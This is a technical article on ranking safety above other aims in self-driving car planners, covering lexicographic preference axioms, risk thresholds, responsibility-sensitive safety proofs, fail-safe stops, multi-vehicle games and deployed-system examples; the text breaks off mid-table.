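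The continuity axiom implies an exchange rate between safety and delay. Let $p$ be arriving on time, $q$ arriving an hour late and $r$ a fatal crash. The axiom requires that some probability of a fatal crash, when otherwise arriving on time, is exactly as bad as the delay. This probability may be tiny, but it can't be zero for anyone who prefers being on time to being late.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that, even without continuity, preferences that satisfy the other three axioms can be represented by lists of utilities compared lexicographically. This goes further than Debreu's theorem, which only rules out representation by a single number. Hausner's result implies that anyone who accepts the other three axioms but refuses any exchange rate between crashes and delays must give one strict priority over the other.

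Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) build on this in *Beyond Scalar Rewards: An Axiomatic Framework for Lexicographic MDPs*, which shares its main title with the driving paper by Abouelazm and colleagues but is a separate work. They replace continuity with an axiom called "Safety First". It assumes an unsafe outcome $o^\dagger$ so bad that, for any two lotteries $p$ and $q$ that contain only safe outcomes,

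$$\varepsilon\,o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0,$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". Even the best safe lottery becomes worse than the worst one as soon as it contains any chance of the unsafe outcome. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, so time and comfort can trade against each other freely.

From these assumptions they derive how to compare any two lotteries. Write $[\alpha, p]$ for a lottery that is safe with probability $\alpha$ and gives $p$ when it is safe. Then

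$$[\alpha,p] \succsim [\beta,q] \iff \alpha > \beta, \ \text{ or } \ \alpha = \beta \text{ and } p \succsim q.$$

The person compares the probability of safety first, and the expected utility given safety only if the probabilities are equal. For the two routes, the probabilities are 0.99999999 and 0.99999998, so the person takes the detour. The parked-car problem therefore follows from the axiom, not from badly chosen scores.

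The paper's own example shows how much the role of reward depends on ties in risk. An agent can choose among four moves, and leaving certain squares carries a 10% chance of disaster. From one of those squares, the best policy gives up a large reward to go the safer way. From another, both directions are equally dangerous, so the policy chooses the one with the reward. The reward affects that choice only because the two risks are identical, which is almost impossible on a road.

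The basic axiom treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, as do the pass-or-fail collision scores described earlier. The general theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues allows a longer list of utilities, which could distinguish minor crashes from fatal ones.

### One policy for every starting point

A driver makes many decisions in a row, so Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to Markov decision processes, the standard model behind reinforcement learning. They add an axiom called memorylessness, under which past events don't change which future is better. For example, taking a risk at one junction doesn't make a car more or less careful at the next.

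In the safety-first version, each reward is multiplied by the probability that the car will stay safe afterwards. If there is a 10% chance of a crash later in the drive, five points of progress made now count as 4.5. This weighting affects only comparisons between equally safe options.

A finite decision problem with ranked rewards provably has one policy that is optimal from every starting point. This policy assigns a fixed action to each situation, without using chance or memory. Ordinary problems with a single reward have the same property, and ranked rewards keep it despite giving up continuity.

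A constrained Markov decision process, the usual alternative, can lose this property. It maximises one expected reward while keeping the expected value of other costs within a budget, such as a crash risk of at most one in a million per trip. Two invented cases show what goes wrong:

- A fast route has a risk of two in a million. A slow one has practically none but takes 20 minutes longer. Always driving fast breaks the budget and always driving slowly leaves it unused. The optimal policy tosses a coin before each trip and saves ten minutes on average.
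- At a junction near the destination, turning without waiting for a bigger gap adds a risk of 0.5 in a million. A car that started round the corner can afford this. A car that has already used 0.8 in a million on the motorway can't. In identical traffic, the best action depends on where each car began.

Both results would be awkward to defend after a crash, because an investigator would have to accept that the car took the riskier route on a coin toss, or that it waited or went because of a motorway it had left ten minutes earlier. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the independence axiom, since constrained problems violate both independence and continuity. A trip-wide budget is the natural reply to Huemer, but it therefore brings back some of the arbitrariness that a ranking avoids.

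The theorem assumes that later rewards count for less on every aim, including the top one. In the safety-first version, a crash in an hour is as bad as a crash now, so the multiplier on later safety rewards is exactly 1 and the theorem as stated doesn't apply. A multiplier just below 1 would meet the condition, but a later crash would then count as slightly less bad than an earlier one.

Shakerinava and colleagues also write that ranked objectives suit only settings in which the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases "may be less common in practice". People accept a little risk each time they drive, so ordinary driving seems poorly suited to a ranking that puts the raw probability of a crash first. The repairs below keep the ranking but replace that probability with a different quantity.

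### A limit on risk restores the lower aims

Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks rank excess risk instead of risk. Each rule $r$ has a risk measure $\rho_r$, which turns the uncertain violation score of a trajectory $\tau$ into one number, and a threshold $\gamma_r$. The score that enters the ranking is

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho_r(\tau) - \gamma_r,\ 0\}.$$

With a threshold of five in a hundred million, the main road and the detour both score zero on safety, so the car takes the main road and saves the hour. If every route exceeds the threshold, the car takes the one that exceeds it least, whatever the delay.

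The threshold solves the parked-car problem, but it abruptly changes how much risk matters. No time saving can justify extra risk above the threshold, while extra risk below it doesn't count at all. A car would accept a rise from zero to 4.9 in a hundred million to save one second or take a bend a little more smoothly. A designer can soften this by keeping the limit as the top priority and adding the remaining risk to a weighted sum with time and comfort at a lower priority. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues has this structure. It seems the most sensible option, although it brings back the need to weigh risk against time and comfort, which strict priority was meant to remove.

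### Tolerances that go round in circles

A tolerance looks like a gentler repair, because it compares trajectories with each other and needs no absolute limit. Take three trajectories with a risk and a cost, in arbitrary units, and a tolerance of 1 on risk:

- $a$ has risk 0 and cost 2.
- $b$ has risk 0.6 and cost 1.
- $c$ has risk 1.2 and cost 0.

Trajectory $b$ beats $a$ because their risks differ by 0.6, which is within the tolerance, and $b$ has the lower cost. Trajectory $c$ beats $b$ for the same reason. But $a$ beats $c$ because its risk is lower by 1.2, which is more than the tolerance. The comparisons form a cycle, so none of the three is best. A planner that kept comparing its current plan with one alternative at a time could switch from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ and back to $a$ forever.

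Filtering avoids the cycle by measuring the tolerance from the lowest risk among all the candidates, as trained policies and the selector of Hajieghrary and colleagues do. The filter always returns an answer, but the answer can depend on candidates it doesn't pick. From $b$ and $c$ alone, it keeps both and picks $c$. If the planner also finds $a$, the lowest risk falls to 0, so the filter drops $c$ and picks $b$.

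| Method | Choice from $b$ and $c$ | Choice from $a$, $b$ and $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order | $b$ | $a$ |
| Tolerance between pairs | $c$ | none, because of the cycle |
| Filter against the best candidate | $c$ | $b$ |
| Fixed threshold of 1 on risk | $b$ | $b$ |

The filter's behaviour has some justification, because finding $a$ shows that a much lower risk was achievable, which makes it reasonable to apply a stricter standard to the car. But the filter also applies a lower standard to a planner with a poorer search, and an auditor can't judge a choice between two logged trajectories without the whole list of candidates.

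A fixed threshold has neither defect. Risk above the threshold is treated as another violation score, so Wongpiromsarn can reuse the original proof that a rulebook's preferences never form a cycle. Rounding scores to fixed levels is consistent for the same reason. Both methods require the designer to specify in advance how much risk is acceptable, whereas a tolerance does not.

### Sharing out a total allowance

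Tolerances also add up over a drive, as in the earlier example of a car that keeps putting off braking. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, deal with this by starting from the total. They consider a strict order potentially "too rigid" because it rules out a large saving in cost for a minimal risk. Their designer chooses a slack $\delta_i$, the most that the whole drive may lose on aim $i$. Each decision may then fall short of the best available action by at most

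$$\eta_i = (1-\gamma)\,\delta_i,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is the limit that Skalse and colleagues proved for trained policies, worked backwards from the total. With a slack of ten seconds and a discount factor of 0.99, each decision may give up a tenth of a second. The limit compares the car with the best it could do on that aim after the higher aims have narrowed its choices.

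The method was tested on route planning with real maps of parts of ten US cities. The car can drive itself only on roads with a limit of at least 30 mph, and the human drives elsewhere. The order of the aims depends on the driver. For an attentive driver, travel time comes first, with a slack of ten seconds so the route can include roads where the car can drive itself. For a tired driver, avoiding manual driving comes first. In a part of Boston, the policy sent attentive drivers on a more direct route and tired ones on a longer route with more automated driving. On the largest map, planning took about 16,200 seconds, compared with 14,500 for a weighted sum. A graphics processor reduced the 16,200 seconds to 526.

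The slack in this test applied to travel time, where a ten-second loss is easy to understand and harmless, and nobody gave up measured safety to save time. To allow slack in collision risk, a designer would have to set an acceptable total for the whole drive, and each decision's share of that total would often be smaller than the error in the car's risk estimates.

### The same ranking can favour four different manoeuvres

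Applying a threshold to an uncertain outcome requires reducing that outcome to a single number, and Wongpiromsarn considers four ways to do this. The expected value is the average over everything that might happen. The worst case is the score of the most harmful possibility. Value at risk (VaR) at 99.9% is the lowest level that the score stays within at least 99.9% of the time, and it doesn't measure how bad the remaining cases are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 99% is the average over the worst 1% of cases.

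For example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and pedestrians are walking on the pavement 25 m ahead. One of them might step into the road, and is more likely to if the car slows down, because people may think it is giving way. The collision score is the square of the impact speed.

| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Score if they do | Expected score | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
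| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 22.5 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed and move 1 m sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping speed does, but less severe. It is more dangerous than keeping speed if risk is measured by the expected score or by the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, but safer if risk is measured by the worst case.

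The ranking puts pedestrian collisions first, lane keeping second, and traffic flow and comfort below both. Each of the four trajectories can win under that order:

| Collision measure and threshold | Lane threshold | Chosen trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 99.9%, threshold 0 | 0 m | Keep speed |
| Worst case, threshold 200 | 0 m | Slow gently |
| Worst case, threshold 0 | 0 m | Brake to a stop |
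| Worst case, threshold 0 | 1 m | Move sideways |

In the top row, pedestrian safety has strict priority with a threshold of zero, yet a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone at 54 km/h counts as no risk at all. That should worry anyone who expects a safety-first ranking to be cautious. A company would most readily publish the order of its rules, but here the risk measure and the thresholds determine the outcome.

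Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best in general and stresses that the method can explain each choice. If another trajectory does better than the chosen one on some rule, the chosen one must do better on a rule that is not lower in priority, in circumstances that have a real chance of occurring. For example, slowing gently holds up traffic, but it reduces the impact if a pedestrian walks out regardless of what the car does. That explanation is accurate, but it doesn't justify setting the threshold at 200.

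### Searching for a policy within the limits

A planner has to search among infinitely many trajectories, which is harder than comparing four. Wongpiromsarn's *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, from September 2026, provides an algorithm for this search. It treats the risk calculation as a black box, which means the planner can obtain the risk of any policy but has no formula for it. A policy here is a short list of numbers that determines the car's manoeuvre.

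The algorithm also needs a limit $L$ on how fast the risk can change as the policy changes. It divides the space of policies into boxes and calculates the risk at the centre of each. Suppose the risk at one centre is 0.30, no policy in the box is further than 0.1 from the centre, and $L$ is 2. Every policy in the box then has a risk between 0.10 and 0.50. If the risk threshold is 0.60, the whole box passes. If the threshold is 0.05 and the algorithm has already found a policy that passes, it can discard the whole box. If the threshold is between 0.10 and 0.50, the algorithm cuts the box in half and checks each half.

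The planner works down the ranking, at each level keeping every policy that might do at least as well as the best one found so far and passing them to the next level. It can stop at any time and return a policy with a certified gap for each rule, which is the most by which the policy's excess risk could exceed the lowest available at that level. If it stops early on the top rule, it may accept a worse result on that rule to do better on lower ones. Ordinary level-by-level planning has the same problem, but this planner reports an upper limit on the loss.

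Wongpiromsarn proves that the gaps are valid after any amount of computing, provided that $L$ is correct and the risk calculation is exact. The gaps shrink to zero with more computing if the policy space consists of boxes and the search samples it well enough. In a test with one rule, two variables and a known answer, the algorithm certified the same gap as the better of two standard search methods and ruled out unsuitable regions much faster. A plain grid search found equally good policies but couldn't certify them.

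The driving test is a simulated motorway merge in which the car has five seconds to move into the gap between a vehicle 45 m ahead and another 35 m behind. All three travel at about 15 m/s. The rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions, not to make the rear driver brake hard, to keep a three-second gap and to stay comfortable. For each policy, the software simulates 200 combinations of driver behaviour, in which the rear driver reacts late a quarter of the time and not at all a tenth of the time. It measures collision risk by averaging the worst 5% of cases, and the risks for braking and following distance by averaging the worst 10%.

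The starting policy ignored the other vehicles and exceeded the braking threshold by 0.28 m/s². The algorithm removed that excess within a millisecond, kept within the collision and distance thresholds, and reduced the discomfort score from 0.60 to 0.40. It reached its final policy within 22 milliseconds, against a budget of 50 milliseconds. That budget excludes the time for calculating risks, which is most of the work in any real planner of this kind. Each run needed about 370 such calculations. Wongpiromsarn notes that in practice a neural network would usually replace the simulations. The certificates don't yet account for that network's errors or for the sampling error of the simulations themselves. The test also estimated $L$ from random samples and added a margin, so even that part of the guarantee depends on the estimate.

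The test provides little evidence about putting safety first, because the collision rule excluded nothing. The algorithm certified the entire space of merges as acceptable on that rule at the first check, about a hundredth of a millisecond into the run. The collision threshold also permits some crashes. It allows an average overlap between vehicles of 1.5 cm across the worst 5% of cases, which is ten simulations out of 200. If the vehicles overlapped by 15 cm in one of those ten and did not touch in the other nine, the average would be exactly 1.5 cm, so a policy could crash in one merge out of 200 and still satisfy the rule.

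A stricter threshold alone would not fix this. Even if none of 200 independent simulations ends in a collision, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. A planner that relied on plain simulation would need hundreds of millions of runs for each policy to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred million from a risk of two in a hundred million. It would also need a model of other drivers that is accurate about behaviour almost nobody has recorded.

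## What is guaranteed, and under which assumptions?

Simulations and test drives can hardly measure very small risks, so engineers also want to prove that a car is safe. Such a proof relies on assumptions instead of miles of driving. Researchers have proved several different things about safety-first driving, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Among the trajectories it compared, the planner never accepts a worse score on a higher rule to improve a lower one | The software compares the scores correctly |
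| The solver approaches a stationary point of the top rule, possibly only a local minimum | Smooth scores, a convex set of controls, enough solver steps |
| The chosen trajectory is the best one in the planner's model | The solver finds the true minimum at every level and finishes in time |
| The car stays in a safe set | It starts there; true positions, correct predictions and exact dynamics; suitable controls exist at every moment |
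| The car never causes a crash | True positions; the car reacts and brakes as assumed; a crash that happens because others exceed the assumed limits counts as their fault |
| Nobody crashes | Every road user obeys the same rules and stays within the same limits |

The guarantees about ordering and optimisation concern only the software, and would hold even if the car's cameras were blocked. The safe-set guarantee, which comes from barrier functions, does concern the car's behaviour on the road. It is easy to overstate, however, because the theorem requires the barrier condition to hold at every moment, whereas the planner of Xiao and colleagues checks it only at the start of each interval and holds the controls constant until the next.

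### Responsibility-sensitive safety

The promise that a car will never cause a crash comes from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance and self-driving technology company, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a proof because demonstrating safety through test driving looked infeasible. They put the human rate at about one death per million hours of driving and aimed for one per billion. At 30 mph, a billion hours is thirty billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Even that distance would not be conclusive, since a car that causes one death per billion hours on average has about a 37% chance of driving a billion hours without one.

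Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims for a car that will "never be part of the *cause* of an accident". It doesn't promise that the car will never crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, can't stop a neighbour from steering into it. RSS turns its goal into five rules: the car must not hit anyone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on right of way when others fail to give it, must take care where visibility is limited, and must avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

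The rule about hitting someone from behind shows how the proofs work. A rear car at speed $v_r$ follows a front car at speed $v_f$. The model assumes that the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, during which it may even be accelerating at up to $a$, and it then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. In the worst case:

- The rear car covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ before it brakes and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$.
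- It needs another $(v_r + a\rho)^2 / 2b_{\min}$ to stop.
- The front car stops after $v_f^2 / 2b_{\max}$.

The gap has to make up the difference, so the safe following distance is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this comes out negative. The formula compares only the stopping points, which is enough because the model gives the rear car the weaker braking. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is the slower one from then on, and the gap keeps shrinking until both cars stand still.

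Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, and the limits are 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for the rear car's braking and 8 m/s² for the front car's. The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes and 55.1 m while braking, and the front car covers 25 m. The safe gap is therefore 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving.

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must respond within 0.5 s and then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap. Before any collision, the gap must first become unsafe, and at that moment it is still just long enough for the required braking to prevent one. The braking therefore ends either with a safe gap, from which the same argument applies again, or with the rear car stopped. *Slow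 Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof for movement along the lane, written in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

RSS defines a safe sideways distance in much the same way. Two cars can collide only when both distances are unsafe, so the distance that became unsafe last determines how each car must respond. When two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, the drifting car must stop moving sideways. If it doesn't, the other car must get out of the way if it can do so while still meeting its own obligations to everyone else.

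Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that a car can work out its obligations to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest. If they had also required the front car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have had to accelerate and brake at the same time. They prove that no such conflict arises on roads where all the lanes are parallel, and that there are no collisions on these roads if every car complies. Junctions and merging lanes need extra definitions, because the obligations can conflict when roads cross at an angle.

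### A car can obey RSS and still hit the car in front

In the example, suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It now stops after 20 m, and the safe gap would have been 45.4 m. If the rear car brakes at only the required 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). (A car in good condition on a dry road could brake harder and stop in time, but the proof doesn't count on that.)

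Under RSS, the rear car is not to blame for this crash. RSS assigns responsibility to whoever failed to respond properly, and a proper response for the front car includes braking no harder than the assumed limit. A driver who braked at 10 m/s² to save a child would therefore be at fault. The claim that a compliant car is never to blame depends on both a theorem about distances and a definition of blame, and a court need not accept that definition.

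Raising the assumed limit reduces the number of such cases but lengthens the gap. If the model allowed the front car to stop instantly, the safe gap in the example would be 65.4 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally under such a rule. They want regulators to set the limits. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the choice of limits as a social one, because it separates the assertive driving a society permits from the aggressive driving it doesn't.

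IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, adopted the idea of writing these assumptions down. According to IEEE, it defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions about other road users that developers have to consider when they build safety models. The standard was also linked to RSS through its working group's outgoing chair, Jack Weast of Intel, which owned Mobileye. The group's status report (IEEE, 2022) thanked him and named an acting chair from Waymo.

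The standard doesn't require developers to use the RSS formula, and IEEE describes several formal models that use such assumptions. A companion document from IEEE (2024) gives methods for choosing and validating the values. Two companies can therefore consider the same list of assumptions but choose different braking limits and keep different gaps. IEEE warns that following the companion document "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

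### Keeping a stop in reserve

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) works because the car acts before a crash becomes unavoidable. A planner that ranks safety first may act too late, because it scores only what happens within its planning horizon.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road, where it can brake at no more than 4 m/s². It needs 50 m and five seconds to stop. A lorry has broken down 52 m ahead, and there is no room to go round it. The planner looks two seconds ahead, which is 40 m at this speed, and ranks collisions first and punctuality second. Keeping speed and braking both have a collision score of zero, so the planner chooses on punctuality and keeps the car's speed. Half a second later, the lorry is 42 m away. Keeping speed still scores zero, although the car can no longer stop in time.

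The collision first falls within the planner's horizon when the lorry is less than 40 m away. Even with full braking from that point, the car hits the lorry at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). Full braking will probably start later than that, because slowing down slightly is enough to move the predicted collision beyond the horizon again. The collision occurs even though the planner applies its ranking correctly at every step.

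A three-second horizon doesn't solve this problem. The car travels 42 m during three seconds of full braking, so the planner can find a collision-free trajectory until the lorry is 42 m away, but by then the car needs 50 m to stop. Safety depends on the car's state at the end of the trajectory. A five-second horizon would be enough here because the car can come to a complete stop within it.

A fail-safe trajectory achieves the same with less planning ahead. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) assumes that the car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre, such as a full stop. At each step, the planner searches for a preferred trajectory that also leaves a verified manoeuvre available at the next step. If it doesn't find one, the car carries out the manoeuvre verified at the previous step.

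With a planning step of 0.2 s, the car would have stopped in time for the lorry:

| Distance to the lorry | Room needed to drive on for 0.2 s and then stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 56 m | 54 m | Drive on, with the stop in reserve |
| 52 m | 54 m | Carry out the stop, which takes 50 m |

The car stops 2 m from the lorry. A longer planning horizon might have made the stop smoother, but the car no longer depends on one for safety.

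The braking rate for the reserve stop is a matter of judgement. Gentler braking is more comfortable but needs more clear road, so more of the planner's preferred trajectories fail the check and the car becomes overcautious. The 2018 method uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. The guarantee covers only the movements that the verification allows for, and a stopped car isn't always safe. On a motorway, its safety depends on the drivers behind, who are responsible under RSS for keeping their distance.

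Censi and colleagues write that ranking at-fault collisions above all others, as one of their rulebooks does, fully captures RSS. The ranking captures how RSS assigns blame, but not the distance a car must keep before anything goes wrong, which the RSS proof depends on. A planner with that ranking and a two-second horizon would still have driven into the lorry.

### When the top rule reads zero by mistake

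Censi and colleagues also claim that a car using a rulebook could learn details such as its minimum clearance from local driving data. Because the rules that protect safety rank higher, they say, the car would adapt "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data".

Suppose an attacker plants recordings that teach the car to leave cyclists 0.1 m of clearance instead of 1.5 m. The collision rule is unchanged and still ranks above the clearance rule, so any outcome in which the car hits the cyclist ranks below any in which it doesn't. The claim is correct in this sense because a rulebook scores actual outcomes, and Censi and colleagues deliberately leave planning out of the paper.

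If a planner's prediction of the cyclist's position can be wrong by 0.3 m, a pass with 0.1 m of predicted clearance may end in a collision even though the planner calculates no violation of the collision rule. A pass with 1.5 m of predicted clearance would have been safe. Corrupting the clearance rule therefore compromises safety, because that rule had been compensating for prediction errors that affect the higher-priority collision rule.

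Sometimes the estimate leaves out a person. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in every 10,000 encounters in which someone is in the car's path. In that encounter, the top rule's score is zero for both braking and driving on, so the lower-priority punctuality rule decides and the car drives on. Giving pedestrians a higher rank or weight wouldn't help, because both scores would still be zero.

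A fleet of 1,000 cars with 20 such encounters each per day would have 7.3 million a year and fail to detect 730 people. If the pedestrian jumps clear or the sensors recover in time in 95% of those cases, the fleet still hits about 37 people a year. An auditor comparing the cars' logs with the ranking would find no violation in any of these crashes, because the logs contain the same zeros that the planner used.

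The planner could account for missed detections by adding the chance of an unseen person to the score. If someone steps out from behind a row of parked vans on one pass in 1,000, and the detector misses one person in 10,000, the chance that someone is there when the road looks clear is about one in ten million. A strict ranking of raw risk would then make the car crawl past every van, while a threshold above one in ten million would again treat the risk to an unseen pedestrian as zero.

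Better detection helps more than any change to the ranking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent systems to detect each object. If two systems each miss one person in 10,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. But fog, darkness or an unusual costume may cause both to fail at once. If such conditions cause even a tenth of each system's misses, both will miss the same person about once in 100,000 encounters, a thousand times as often. Mobileye hopes to validate its sensing with about 100,000 hours of recordings instead of a billion hours of driving. That plan depends on this redundancy, so the systems' independence needs as much testing as their accuracy.

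### Several cars that each put safety first

So far, only one car has been choosing its trajectory. If several cars rank their aims strictly, the best trajectory for each depends on what the others do. *Posetal Games* (Zanardi, Zardini and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation with game theory. In a posetal game, each player compares outcomes using its own prioritised scores, some of which may be unranked against each other, as in a rulebook.

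The intended solution is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of trajectories in which no vehicle could get a better outcome, by its own ranking, by changing only its own trajectory. Such a combination doesn't always exist. For example, suppose a lorry is following a coach on an otherwise empty two-lane road, too far back for them to collide. The lorry's ranking favours being in the same lane as the coach, to save fuel in its slipstream, but the coach's ranking favours being in a different lane from the lorry. Whichever lanes they are in, one of them could get a better outcome by switching.

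*Posetal Games* gives two conditions on the players' priorities, each of which ensures that an equilibrium exists when every player has a finite number of trajectories. Existence is easy to prove in one case, which has the form of the earlier "urban driving games" described in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026). All the cars share one collision score, which has strict priority, and each car's remaining costs depend only on its own trajectory. The combination of trajectories with the lowest collision score and, among those that tie, the lowest total of personal costs is then an equilibrium. If a car could do better by changing its trajectory alone, it would lower either the shared score or, without changing that score, its own cost and therefore the total. Both are impossible because the combination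 already has the lowest score and the lowest total among ties.

Games with weighted costs have a similar condition. According to *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (2026), an equilibrium exists if each car's cost consists of a part that depends only on that car and parts that it shares equally with each neighbour. The lorry and the coach meet neither condition because their objectives favour opposite outcomes.

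An equilibrium can be a poor outcome. Suppose a car and a tractor arrive at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge, which the car can cross in 5 s and the tractor in 40 s. The tractor loses 5 s if the car goes first, and the car loses 40 s if the tractor does. Both outcomes are equilibria because the waiting driver could set off earlier only by causing a collision. The drivers' identical safety-first priorities don't determine who goes first, and the two will crash if each expects the other to wait. Traffic law helps because it lets both drivers expect the same equilibrium.

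Economists measure this kind of waste by the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. At the bridge, it is 8 if we count only delay. *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues, 2022) proves upper bounds on this ratio for driving games. The bounds depend on how much drivers care about keeping their distance compared with comfort and progress, and on how strongly they react to the number of cars nearby. In simulations with trained policies, the equilibria were efficient and stayed within the bounds. But the proofs assume that each car commits to its whole trajectory in advance, and they add the cost of being close to others to each car's personal costs, which a strict ranking forbids. The bounds therefore don't limit the delay in a game between cars that use strict rankings. At the bridge, the ratio grows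 without limit as the tractor gets slower.

Whether a crash can be an equilibrium depends on how the top-priority rule scores collisions. Suppose two cars approach each other on a single-track road, 60 m apart, each travelling at 15 m/s and able to brake at 5 m/s². Each needs 22.5 m to stop, so they avoid a crash only if both brake. If the top rule scores only whether a collision happens, and delay comes second, a car has no reason to brake when the other won't, because braking adds delay without preventing the collision. It is therefore an equilibrium for neither car to brake. If the top rule scores impact speed instead, each car does better to brake even when the other doesn't, because braking cuts the closing speed from 30 m/s to about 17 m/s. The only equilibrium is then for both to brake.

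Both papers on posetal games show that adding priorities to a ranking can remove equilibria but never create new ones. Lercher and colleagues use this to separate the law from private aims. Lawmakers rank the legal rules, and each operator may add aims that don't override that ranking. Every equilibrium of the resulting game is also an equilibrium under the law alone, so each player breaks the law as little as it can, given what the others do. However, the resulting game may have no equilibrium. If the only rule is against collisions, every choice of lanes by the lorry and the coach is an equilibrium, but adding their private aims removes all of them.

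They tested the approach on ships, whose traffic rules apply to pairs of vessels and can conflict when a third appears. For example, a ship may have to hold its course while one vessel overtakes it, but turn to give way to another crossing its path. In seven simulated encounters with up to four vessels, the method showed that each rule broken in the agreed plan was either impossible to keep or overridden by a conflicting rule of higher or unranked priority.

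The ships reach agreement by exchanging proposals. In one version, each ship broadcasts the equilibria it finds, based on cautious assumptions about the others' private aims, and all the ships adopt the best one that everybody has proposed. In another version, which needs less computation, the ships take turns choosing their best response to the current plan until none wants to change. This process settled within about three rounds in the tests, although some encounters needed up to 20 starting plans to find the best equilibrium. In general, it may never settle. Miller and Mitra add in *Multi-agent motion planning using differential games with lexicographic preferences* that taking turns can be slow for vehicles with ranked aims, because each response is a hard planning problem.

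Both versions require every vessel to follow the protocol. Lercher and colleagues' method can identify a ship whose action is not a best response under the law, but it can't make the ship change course. Human drivers don't broadcast their plans, so a self-driving car at the bridge would have to infer from the tractor's movements whether its driver intends to wait.

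## What do deployed self-driving cars show about the limits?

Cars that already carry passengers could show how a strict ranking of aims works outside proofs and simulations, if their makers disclose how the software orders those aims. nuTonomy came close to doing so in 2019, when Censi and colleagues wrote that planning with a rulebook that engineers have completed to a total order is "how the nuTonomy cars work". They added in a footnote that the functions they described were "not necessarily representative of current and future products", and that their sample rulebooks illustrated the approach but were not the exact ones in the cars.

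Aptiv, nuTonomy's parent company, makes a similar statement in an undated article about what it calls structured AI. Its engineers encode a hierarchy of traffic rules, common practices and driving preferences that prioritizes avoiding collisions. A car may therefore stop at a green light for a jaywalker, or cross a solid line to pass a double-parked lorry. The second example concerns progress more than safety. Aptiv also defines a driver's main responsibility as "Get to the destination safely and avoid collision", which doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable to reach the destination.

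Other companies describe a learned driver with a separate check, such as Waymo's onboard validation layer. NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional safety system, and Mobileye has long presented responsibility-sensitive safety as a limit on what its planner proposes. A check like this gives the conditions it tests strict priority, because it rejects any trajectory that fails them, however much progress the trajectory would make. The choice among the trajectories that pass depends on what the network has learned. None of these descriptions includes an ordered list of aims or the associated tolerances.

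Tesla has argued against writing such a list. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, wrote that human values are very hard to put into code and that a network can learn them from human driving. Elluswamy's example was a car choosing between driving through a large puddle and entering an empty oncoming lane, the same manoeuvre that Chang and colleagues use to illustrate conflicting aims. Many drivers would go round the puddle if the road ahead were clear, but a strict ranking with lane keeping above comfort forbids this unless an engineer has added a tolerance.

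### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too early. In a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to software features that keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While the car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and resumed driving.

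Those features were not new, but the behaviour appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the car predicts other road users' intentions. A better or worse forecast can expose a faulty priority, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose the software adds 5 points for passing a stopped school bus and 8 for impeding one.

| Option | Passing the bus | Impeding the bus | Total |
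|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, with the old forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, with the new forecast | 0 | 8 | 8 |
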